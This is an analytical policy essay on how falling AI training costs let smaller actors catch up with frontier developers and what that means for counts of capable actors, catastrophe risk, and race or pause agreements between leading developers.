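If methods improve 3.5× a year and hardware 1.3×, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget needs three years to match one of the leader's models. If methods improve only 1.9× a year at the group's scale, it needs five years. In that case, a government that applied the frontier's rate of progress to small actors would underestimate its time to prepare by two years.

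But the group in that calculation is implausibly poor. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys about 10¹⁷ operations, so a training run of 10¹⁸ operations costs $10. A group with $1 million could afford 10²³ operations, which is more than the 1.3 × 10²² that *On the Origin* uses for 2023 but far less than the largest runs of that year, since GPT-4 passed 10²⁵. Such a group would get most of the benefit of the transformer. It would miss the improvements that help only at scales it can't reach, and outsiders have no good way to know how many of those the leading companies have found.

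Using the LSTM as the starting point is a deeper problem, because a follower who wants to match a leader's transformer will also use a transformer. How badly an LSTM would have done doesn't matter to either of them. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the starting point matters with an example in which a series of ever larger transformers improves by 63% a year measured against LSTMs and by 0% measured against ordinary transformers.

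The catch-up rate depends only on what has improved since the leader trained its model. Scher's median for 2023 to 2025 was 16× a year, even though everyone was already using transformers. Better data, post-training and distillation probably explain much of that, and *On the Origin* barely covers them. Its results are therefore evidence that a leader with a growing budget can pull further ahead, but weaker evidence that followers will be slow to reach the leader's earlier level.

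*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of scale-dependence, in which better algorithms raise capability only if a developer has enough training compute to use them. Under this assumption, if a leader published a method that needs 10²⁷ operations, a group with 10²³ would gain nothing from it until its own compute had grown. Real methods depend less on scale, since a transformer beats an LSTM even on a very small training run.

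Large budgets may also help developers find new methods. Josephson, who worked with Sanderson on the GPT-2 experiments, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that ideas that look useless in small tests will be discovered mainly by people who can afford large tests. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few companies carry out frontier runs. Josephson replies that a leading company's "small" experiment may now use hundreds of top-end chips, which is more than an independent researcher can get for any experiment. That seems right, and it matters more now that the companies publish less, because a method that only they can discover may stay with them for some time.

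### Mixture-of-experts and reinforcement learning

Two of the most important recent methods don't fit neatly into this evidence. One is the mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many specialised sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can be very large without needing much more computing. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a fixed gain of at most 2×. Forethought points to later papers that estimate 7× at 10²² operations and 20× at 10²⁰. In both cases, the gain rises with compute. If those papers are right, *On the Origin* understates how much of past progress depended on scale. However, the larger estimate is for the smaller scale, which is odd if the gain rises with compute and suggests that its size is still uncertain.

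Sanderson and colleagues estimate the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7× to 11×. The upper figure comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta needed 30.8 million hours on better chips for a Llama model that was no stronger. That figure also includes the gains from everything else DeepSeek did well. Still, the comparison shows that a follower can benefit from a scale-dependent method. Despite American restrictions on chip exports, DeepSeek had plenty of compute to benefit from mixture-of-experts.

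Reinforcement learning is the bigger gap in the evidence, because it has driven much of the recent progress. When developers use it to train reasoning models, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. Forethought expects the benefit to depend on scale, because training has nothing to reinforce if a model never solves a problem, and small models seem to level off earlier than large ones. But no experiment has cleanly measured how the benefit grows with compute, and Forethought calls the evidence suggestive at best. *On the Origin* doesn't cover reasoning models, which came after the period it studies.

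Even if reinforcement learning works well only at large scale, followers might not need to do it themselves. A small developer can train its model on a stronger model's worked solutions (distillation) and skip the stage at which its own model fails at everything. The follower would then pay only to copy what the leader had paid to discover.

Some methods favour small developers. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce and hurts when it is abundant, so a developer with enough compute should train on all the available data. Better filters might therefore help a university group, but they would not help a company at the frontier.

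### The case for convergence

By contrast, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, argues that adding compute improves models less and less, so "meek" models trained on small budgets will end up nearly as good as the best.

Their measure of quality is loss, the error a model makes when it predicts the next token of a text. Lower is better. They take a formula from earlier research on how loss falls with compute, C:

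L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can remove the 1.7, because human writing is never completely predictable. The rest shrinks slowly as C grows, by about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute.

The paper compares a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who starts at $1,000 and raises spending 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit equally from hardware that improves 1.4× a year and methods that improve 2.8× a year. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following.

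| Year | Leader's budget | Loss of the $1,000 model | Loss of the leader's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The leader's advantage peaks after 3.3 years and then declines, even though its budget keeps growing. By year fifteen, the leader would have to spend $195 billion on a single model to be ahead by 0.03. Both models are approaching 1.7, and the leader's is already most of the way there.

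How soon the peak comes depends heavily on the exponent. Replacing 0.155 with an older estimate of 0.057 moves the peak to about ten years. The growth of the leader's spending matters less. Even if the leader stopped raising its budget after five years, the difference in loss would hardly change.

In the same calculation, the leader's time to prepare grows even as the difference in loss falls. The $1,000 developer reaches the leader's year-three loss in about year six, a delay of under three years, but doesn't reach its year-ten loss until year nineteen, a delay of more than nine. Convergence in this sense means that the follower's model is nearly as good as the leader's at any given moment. But if a dangerous capability appears at a loss of 1.71, a follower at 1.80 doesn't have it and won't for years.

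The calculation also assumes that a $1,000 developer gets the full benefit of every new method, but *On the Origin*, which has the same lead author, contradicts this. If the small developer's methods improve only 1.9× a year while the leader's improve 2.8×, the difference peaks at about 0.30 and is still 0.17 in year ten. The two models still converge, but the gap is about twice as large when the leader is spending hundreds of millions. Scale-dependence therefore delays convergence but doesn't prevent it, as long as the loss does level off.

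People who only want to run a model catch up faster than those who train one. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use Epoch AI's slowest estimate of how fast prices fall, 9× a year. At that rate, a user with a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. Training a model that much larger takes roughly 81 times the compute, because developers increase the training text along with the model. The user soon reaches the best model available and can go no further, assuming somebody is willing to sell or give it to them.

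The evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens quickly closed in on the best models overall. For training budgets, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson had to use the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for compute. By that measure the gap was constant or even growing, a result they call inconclusive. The convergence argument is therefore better supported for customers, who depend on the developers, than for groups that could build a dangerous model on their own.

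### Small errors and large differences in ability

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase. Suppose two models differ in loss by 0.03, the figure for year fifteen, and the whole difference falls on one token in a hundred. On those tokens the difference is 3, so the weaker model typically gives the right answer a probability 20 times lower. If those are the tokens where a chemist names the right reagent, the weaker model is much worse at chemistry, even though it writes almost as well.

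Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson concede that a skill can matter a lot in practice while hardly affecting a model's average loss. Learning the rules of elementary arithmetic, for example, helps a model predict only a few tokens in a text, but it matters a lot to anyone who needs a sum done. They defend loss as a measure by fitting a curve between it and scores on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Differences in test scores then follow the same pattern as differences in loss, starting small, growing large and eventually shrinking. But no model in their data scored above 80%, so part of the convergence may reflect the limits of the test.

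The calculation also extends to tasks in which a model has to get several answers right in a row. The more steps a task has, the longer the leader keeps its advantage. Other actors could therefore catch up on single questions well before they catch up on dangerous tasks, which usually take many steps.

Another of their arguments weakens their case, at least with these numbers. They argue that as two models become more similar, an ideal judge needs more text to tell with 95% confidence which one predicts it better. By their formula, the judge needs about 13 tokens in year three and 30, a sentence or two, in year ten. A human reader would need far more, but the models are still not close to identical by the time the leader is spending $336 million.

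Reinforcement learning and training on machine-written text could undermine the argument altogether. The formula describes models that imitate a fixed body of human writing, which contains only so much to learn. A model that learns by solving problems isn't limited to what people have written, and it has no obvious equivalent of the 1.7. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are uncertain whether their conclusions apply to such models, which are now the ones that matter most. Returns may still diminish, as they eventually do in games when programs approach perfect play, but nobody knows where the limit is in software engineering or biology. Until someone does, it is reasonable to expect convergence for abilities with a natural limit, but expecting it for open-ended ones is a guess.

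### Whether a stronger model can offset a weaker one

If the leader does stay well ahead, its model could help protect people from attackers using weaker models, but only against some kinds of attack. In computer security, attackers and defenders often look for the same software flaws. A stronger model may find a flaw before a weaker one does, and once the flaw is fixed, no attacker can use it. A small advantage can be enough here, much as a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit in a financial market.

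With biological weapons, a defender can have the better AI model and still lose, because designing a toxic agent is easier than finding a cure. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for an agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. They cite a review by Garfinkel and Dafoe of how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more. It found that the shift varied widely between military technologies, with missiles among those that probably favour the attacker.

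So a lead over the attackers' models isn't enough by itself. Each dangerous capability requires a separate estimate of how strong a model the defence needs and whether the leader will have one before the k-th actor gets the capability. If the defence needs only a slightly better model, even a leader whose advantage is shrinking can provide it, but even a very large lead offers no protection when no foreseeable model would be good enough.

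Convergence would hurt defenders most where they depend on having the better model. The leader would still have far more compute to run its models on, and Pilz and colleagues expect this to help even near a performance ceiling. A company with a hundred times the compute can run a hundred times as many copies of a model and so check much more code. The extra copies would do little against an attacker who needs to release a pathogen only once.

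The lead is also largest against individuals and much smaller against a hostile state or a careless company with a large budget. It can shrink further if the leader chooses to slow down for safety. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader may be unable to use its strongest model for defence if it can't control that model. The leader may therefore have to give up some of its lead to make the model safe enough to use for defence.

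## How a falling cost adds actors and risk

An attacker with a weaker model than the leader's can still do serious harm, especially with a pathogen. The risk therefore depends partly on how many potential attackers can afford a dangerous capability at all. That number rises as the cost falls, and how fast it rises depends on how much money those potential attackers have.

### Turning a price into a head count

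Let N(t) be the number of actors whose budget is at least C(t), the cost of the capability after t years. A few companies and governments can spend billions of dollars on one project, many more can spend millions, and a huge number can spend thousands. A power law is a simple way to describe budgets this unequal:

N(t) = N₀ × (C₀ / C(t))^α

Here N₀ is the number of actors who could pay the original cost, C₀. The exponent α determines how fast that number grows as the cost falls. If α is 0.7, the number of actors who can pay grows about fivefold every time the cost falls tenfold.

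In the following invented example, a capability costs $1 billion at first, five actors can pay for it, and α is 0.7.

| Year | Cost if it falls tenfold a year | Actors who can pay | Cost if it falls threefold a year | Actors who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 5 | $1 billion | 5 |
| 1 | $100 million | 25 | $333 million | 11 |
| 2 | $10 million | 126 | $111 million | 23 |
| 3 | $1 million | 629 | $37 million | 50 |

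Both rates are within the range of estimates for training costs, but after three years they give numbers of actors that differ by a factor of more than twelve. The exponent α matters just as much. If costs fall tenfold each year, an α of 0.5 gives 158 actors in year three, and an α of 1 gives 5,000.

It makes sense to read 629 as a rough count of the organisations that could find $1 million, could hire the engineers and would consider such a project. Far more could find the money alone, including plenty of ordinary mid-sized companies. The count holds only if budgets don't grow and every actor trains its own model. Free copies of a model would raise it much faster.

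### Who wants the capability, and who can stop them

An actor that can afford a capability may still not think it worth the price. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research institute RAND, models the decision to buy. Each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it, so the purchase becomes worthwhile for more actors as the cost falls.

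Meanwhile, the governments that control the capability will tolerate only a certain amount of access. They have to police the gap between that amount and private demand, and the gap widens every year even if their policy never changes. Eventually they may be unable to sustain the enforcement required. Sytsma finds that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them, so falling costs don't make failure inevitable.

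Suppose, in the invented example, that everyone who can afford the capability wants it, and that governments accept 20 holders and can keep another 100 from getting it. If the cost falls tenfold a year, demand passes 120 just before the end of year two. An export control that tripled the cost for everybody would delay that by less than six months, because the cost falls by a factor of three in that time. If the cost fell only threefold a year, the same control would delay it by a full year.

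Doubling the number of actors that governments can stop, from 100 to 200, would gain them four and a half months. That is a small gain if it requires twice as many inspectors. Sytsma therefore recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

Raising the cost also affects some buyers much more than others. A state that values a capability at $5 billion will pay $300 million for it almost as readily as $100 million. A gang that expects to earn $2 million from a capability will give up if its cost rises from $1.5 million to $4.5 million. Sytsma's model fits the gang better than it fits a group that wants destruction for its own sake, because it's hard to say what price would deter such a group.

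### A forecast from 2024

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contains one of the first detailed projections of how training costs would fall. Scharre assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months and hardware price-performance every 2.1 years. Together these cut the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of about 3.7 a year or, by his rounding, roughly 1,000 over five years.

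Scharre estimated that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $50 million in 2022. He projected that an equally capable model would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. A new frontier model would cost $1.5 billion in 2026, and matching it would cost $30 million by 2029 and $2 million by 2031. If five actors can afford the $1.5 billion and budgets follow the same invented power law, about 77 could afford to match that model by 2029 and about 515 by 2031.

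The figure for 2024 held up well. DeepSeek's V3 model, released that December, was stronger than the original GPT-4. It cost $5.6 million to train, at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Like Scharre's $50 million, this covers only the final training run.

The projection was probably too cautious by 2026. Scharre's rates imply that matching GPT-4 in 2026 would take about 4 × 10²³ operations. Scher and Shah both forecast that by September 2026, fewer operations would be enough to train a model far better than GPT-4. The difference may arise because Scharre's rate for algorithmic efficiency is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate, which covers only pre-training. The $1.5 billion figure for a frontier model is harder to check because the leading companies rarely publish what their training runs cost.

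Scharre also asked what would happen to developers who couldn't buy better chips, which is the position American export controls were meant to put China in. If the controls worked perfectly, the $1.5 billion model of 2026 would cost such a developer over $10 billion. The developer couldn't keep pace with the frontier, but better methods would let it match each frontier model two to three years later.

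In practice, Chinese developers have been closer than that, since many of the open-weight models that trail the frontier by a year or less are Chinese. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release of one such model, Kimi K3, had squeezed a year of unsettled policy debate into a single news cycle.

This doesn't refute Scharre, because the controls were far from perfect. By his account, Chinese firms had bought about 100,000 chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules, and they could also smuggle chips or rent computing abroad. His projection also didn't account for distillation.

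One of his figures for restricted developers looks wrong. He says their cost would fall from $10 billion to about $50 million in four years through better methods alone. At his own rate, better methods would cut the cost 52-fold in that time, to about $190 million. A fall to $50 million would also require better chips, which these developers can't get. The lag of two to three years still holds, but it applies to a developer that can spend about as much as the leader originally did. A restricted group with $50 million would wait more than five years.

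Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, gives a similar period for people who run a model somebody else has trained. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she observes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. There are far more people who can run a trained model than groups able to train one, so the number of actors added over the same two years can differ greatly between the two.

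Reporting rules based on training compute can also lead governments to count the wrong group of developers. In 2023 the US government told developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Scharre projected that this much compute would cost $155 million in 2024 and $30 million in 2029, since only cheaper hardware lowers the price. But matching such a model's 2024 capabilities would cost under $1 million by 2028. A government that tracked only developers above the threshold would therefore miss most of those with the capability.

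### From a head count to a probability

Suppose that each of N actors has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that what one does has no bearing on the others. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.1%, the risk from five actors is about 0.5% a year. With the numbers of actors in the invented example, it rises to 2.5% after one year, 12% after two and 47% after three, even though the average actor is no more dangerous than before. For the risk from 629 actors to fall back to 0.5%, each would have to be about 126 times less likely to cause a catastrophe.

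As long as the risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of actors. If the cost falls tenfold a year and the number of actors grows fivefold, the risk also grows about fivefold. A threefold fall in cost roughly doubles the risk.

But nobody has measured p, and 0.1% is only an illustration. With 629 actors, a p of 1% makes a catastrophe almost certain, and a p of 0.001% gives a risk of 0.6%. The formula is useful for working out how much adding actors changes the risk, but it can't establish how large the risk is.

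### Shared obstacles and different newcomers

Assuming that actors are independent probably exaggerates the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of attack is possible, and that if it is, each actor has a 1% chance of carrying it out in a given year. Each actor's overall probability is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one attack by 629 actors falls from 47% to 10%. With five actors, that chance hardly changes.

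The expected number of attacks stays the same, though. In the one case in ten where the attack is possible, about six actors carry it out. Shared obstacles therefore make a catastrophe less likely but worse if it happens. Real attackers can also learn from each other, so one successful attack may lead to several more. Alternatively, it may frighten governments into stopping the rest.

The formula also gives every newcomer the same p as the original five. Those five would be large companies or governments with a lot to lose, while the newcomers could be anyone. The risk in year three is about 6.5% if each of the 624 newcomers is a tenth as dangerous as each of the original five, and over 99% if each is ten times as dangerous.

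A university department that can barely afford to train a model might well be less dangerous than a large company, because it wants to publish papers and has few means of doing harm. But the new actors also include criminals. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence institute, cites a May 2026 Google report on criminals who were preparing to attack many targets through a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google was highly confident that they had used AI to help develop the exploit. Criminals have different motives from frontier developers, so a p estimated from how frontier developers behave would be misleading.

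### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if almost anybody could cause mass destruction. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea. Governments could have banned glass, but they could never have collected all of it. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

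Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black one would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

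Under the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, and the world can't reliably solve problems that need every country to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

If one person in ten million belonged to this residual, the world would contain about 800 of them. While a dangerous capability costs $1 billion, they can use it only by gaining control of a very rich organisation or stealing from one. Once it costs as much as a laptop, most of them can buy it. Their p would be close to 1, so the risk would depend far more on how many of them there are than on the size of the whole population.

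Bostrom points out that the more destructive a single attack is, the harder it can be to carry out and still leave the world vulnerable. A vulnerability can also close, for instance when protection becomes affordable. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. A planner who accepts this modest claim still needs to know whether any particular AI capability is a black ball.

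In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that because new technologies grow out of existing ones, researchers could map which of them lie ahead, identify the dangerous ones in advance and avoid them. Ćirković also objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group, since people join it because of what happens to them. The paper proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create a large share of its members. The main example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death.

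A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but the general point weakens the formula's assumption that p is constant. If Ćirković is right, governments can reduce the danger by giving fewer people a reason to want destruction. They could also increase the danger, because harsh surveillance meant to catch the apocalyptic residual might enlarge that group.

### Mistakes by well-meaning actors

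More actors can mean more risk even if none of them wants to do harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all care about the common good and can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the value of the step and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, one person who wrongly estimates its value as positive is enough to cause the harm, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a person.

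In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, released some because he thought a few would do little harm and would remind settlers of home. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, each agent estimates the value of a step as its true value V plus a random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, an agent mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. With normally distributed errors and a true value one standard deviation below zero, p is about 16%. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

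With hundreds of actors, at least one will probably act on even a very bad idea, such as releasing the weights of a dangerous model or running a training experiment that everybody else considers reckless. If the idea's true value is three standard deviations below zero, a single actor mistakes it for a good one about once in 740 times. The probability that at least one actor goes ahead is 0.7% with five actors and 57% with 629.

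Bostrom and colleagues also assume independent errors, but AI developers read the same research and argue with each other, so their errors are likely to overlap and the risk would grow more slowly with the number of actors. Bostrom and colleagues suggest reducing the risk further in ways such as sharing reasoning before acting or having each agent demand a higher estimate before going ahead. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations for two agents and 1 for four. To set such a threshold, an agent usually has to know or guess how many others could act, which is easy with five frontier companies and much harder with an unknown number of groups in many countries.

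The same mathematics gives a reason to welcome more actors. If a step is good, a larger group is more likely to contain somebody who sees its value and takes it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues for acting alone, citing a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly support their advice to hold back. The argument is good for most uses of AI, because people can abandon a bad idea and keep a good one, but it is much weaker for a release or an experiment that nobody can undo.

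### What attackers still need

How the hydrogen bomb works was once a closely guarded secret. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no private group is known to have had one, because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. An estimate of how many actors would have the bomb, based only on how easily they could learn how it works, would have been far too high.

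Most people who can do harm don't want to. A count of actors who can afford a capability includes hospitals, insurers and the security firms that would use it for defence. Those who do want to do harm usually also need materials, practical skill and an organisation that can keep a secret.

These limits all affect p. Suppose that 5% of actors want to carry out an attack, 20% of those can get the materials, and 10% of those have the necessary skill. Multiplying the three gives the p of 0.1% used earlier. If governments cut the share who can get the materials from 20% to 2%, the yearly risk from 629 actors would fall from 47% to 6%. But AI might supply the skill. If the materials stayed as easy to get as before and half of those who had them also had the skill, instead of a tenth, the risk would be 96%.

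The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much can depend on skill. It had money, members and a willingness to kill, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have died, because the cult had grown a vaccine strain that is harmless to people. The failure of such a rich and determined group supports the objection, but it is also worrying, because an AI adviser might have caught the mistake.

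Sytsma expects the materials and other inputs for particular attacks to stay scarce after the models become common. That would keep the number of capable attackers well below the number of people with the models, at least for weapons that need unusual materials.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In a reply to Bostrom, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series that shows small groups doing more and more damage over time with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also warns against basing policy on very unlikely but extreme cases. Anyone who claims a long-run trend should be able to show such data. But a flat trend in the past would be limited evidence about a capability that no small group has had before, and a catastrophe that happens once a century leaves very little data.

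More direct evidence may come from predictions about AI itself. Developers and government testing institutes now treat a major terrorist attack that uses AI as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. The paper makes nine predictions about how the first such attack may happen by cyber, biological or chemical means, and events could prove each of them wrong.

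The objection about materials is weakest for hacking, because a hacker needs a computer, a model and a target with a flaw. Criminals still need people to run the operation and ways to collect and launder the money, but existing gangs have both.

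## Lead over the runner-up and lead over the many

A rival superpower, a criminal gang and a terrorist group may all eventually obtain the same capability, but at very different times, so how long the leader has to prepare depends on which of them it is preparing for.

Suppose an analyst lists all actors in the order in which they become able to obtain a given capability, and labels the dates T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. The leader's runner-up margin is T₂ − T₁, and its diffusion margin is Tₖ − T₁. Since Tₖ can't come before T₂, the diffusion margin is never shorter than the runner-up margin.

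The two margins can be equal, though. If the second developer publishes its model's weights as soon as it finishes training, thousands of others get the capability the same day. The lead over the runner-up is therefore the least time the leader can expect to have before many others catch up, and a leader whose closest rival releases open-weight models shouldn't plan on much more.

In other cases, a second actor getting the capability changes very little. Suppose the leader's model can find flaws in banking software, and another company's model can do so three months later. If that company guards its model and reports the flaws to the banks, the leader can keep preparing as before. The trouble starts when a gang that wants to rob the banks gets the capability, and the gang may be the hundredth actor to get it.

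### How long a smaller budget has to wait

The earlier formula for how long an actor has to wait can be written more simply. If g is the factor by which the cost falls each year and the actor's budget is 1/R of what the leader spent, the wait in years is

t = ln R / ln g

An actor with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches the same capability about 50 months after the leader if g is 3, 20 months after if g is 16, and 13 months after if g is 60. The value of 3 is roughly Ho and colleagues' estimate for pre-training. The values of 16 and 60 are the median and the weighted average from Scher's MIRI study, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. All three values cover only the fall in training compute. If hardware also improves by 1.3× a year, the delays are about 41, 18 and 13 months.

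Each further tenfold cut in the budget adds another 25 months of delay when g is 3, 10 months when it is 16 and 7 months when it is 60. A group with a ten-thousandth of the leader's budget would wait more than eight years at the slowest rate and 27 months at the fastest.

Suppose the runner-up is three months behind at all three rates. This could easily happen, because a company that can spend as much as the leader doesn't have to wait for the cost to fall. Its delay depends instead on things like when its researchers have the same idea or when its chips arrive. Someone who tracked only the runner-up would see a three-month lead in every case, while the lead over the smaller group could be anywhere from just over one year to more than four.

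### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only actors who train their own models and have the engineers and data to do so. It leaves out actors who get access to models through theft, open releases or paid online services.

If the smaller group also doubles its budget every year, the effect is the same as doubling g, and its wait at the slowest rate falls from 50 months to 31. But g may be lower for small budgets because, as Forethought notes, some methods help much more in large training runs.

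The leader's own conduct matters too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's discoveries. The second source dries up as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research and δ the share of the gap that copying closes each month. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

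ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind while the leader keeps moving, but would need twelve months to catch up if the leader stopped. Under these assumptions, about four fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. Gan inferred this share from the assumed lead and catch-up time rather than measuring it.

If the share is roughly right, a leader that pauses also slows down the actors behind it. The arrival formula leaves this out because it holds g fixed. Small groups would probably slow down too, since they rely on published methods and on the outputs of stronger models. But they wouldn't stop, because they could still do some research of their own and buy better hardware.

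### Making a deal with the runner-up

A runner-up is usually a well-known company or government with a lot to lose. The leader can talk to it, watch it and threaten to respond if it speeds up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies whether two companies would hold back out of self-interest alone. Each company chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more capable company gets too far ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When this risk is low, the companies race. At intermediate levels, racing and holding back are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable.

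A company in this game can pause, watch its rival and resume if the rival stops holding back. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The two companies therefore need to see each other's progress.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar result for two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If a state thinks losing control of the system would be much worse than losing the race, pausing can be in its own interest. Under some conditions, both states prefer a joint pause but each fears the other will cheat, so they need a way to build trust.

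Roussel and colleagues justify using only two players by the immense concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. That is reasonable for a system that only the two richest programmes could build, but much less so for a capability that the frontier passed three years ago, because many more actors may now be able to afford it.

The leader can't make this kind of deal with many actors. It may not know who some of them are, let alone what they want or what would deter them. Even if ninety-nine groups sign and keep an agreement, the next group to gain the capability hasn't promised anything.

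A deal between the top two also doesn't stop others from catching up. Suppose the two leading developers agree to go no further for five years after reaching a dangerous capability. At g = 16, a group with a hundredth of their original budget matches them after 20 months, and one with a ten-thousandth does so after 40. If the two developers also kept their methods secret, g would probably fall, but even at g = 3 the group with a hundredth of the budget matches them before the five years are up. Pilz and colleagues similarly think a joint pause by leading developers would probably work only while few actors have the capability.

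The deal also weakens over time. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes its research can move faster than it could have at the start. The follower's catch-up time drops from 12 months to 8.6 after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. Catching a cheat in time therefore takes more and more monitoring. With Gan's illustrative costs, monitoring stops being worthwhile for the two countries after about 19 months.

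The model doesn't include a third country. In reality, a country that hadn't signed the agreement could also add computing power, and wouldn't need to hide doing so.

A runner-up that is very close behind is also harder to bargain with. Gan finds that if a follower six months behind has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So a leader that hopes to negotiate still needs a decent lead over the runner-up.

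### The case for watching the runner-up

Armstrong and colleagues give a reason why the second team may matter more than all the others. In their race model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A successful system is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

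Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the second is behind the first by Δ. To win, the second team must set its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the first team's level. That is then its chance of success. If it accepts defeat instead, it can expect s × (1 − e). It therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. If enmity is at its maximum of 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, it takes so few precautions that the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and half the enmity, the risk is 60%.

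This result doesn't depend on the third team's capability. Extra teams increase the danger only because they make it more likely that one is close behind the leader. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, and the risk of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, so that skill matters more than skipping precautions, the risk rises from 23% to 45%.

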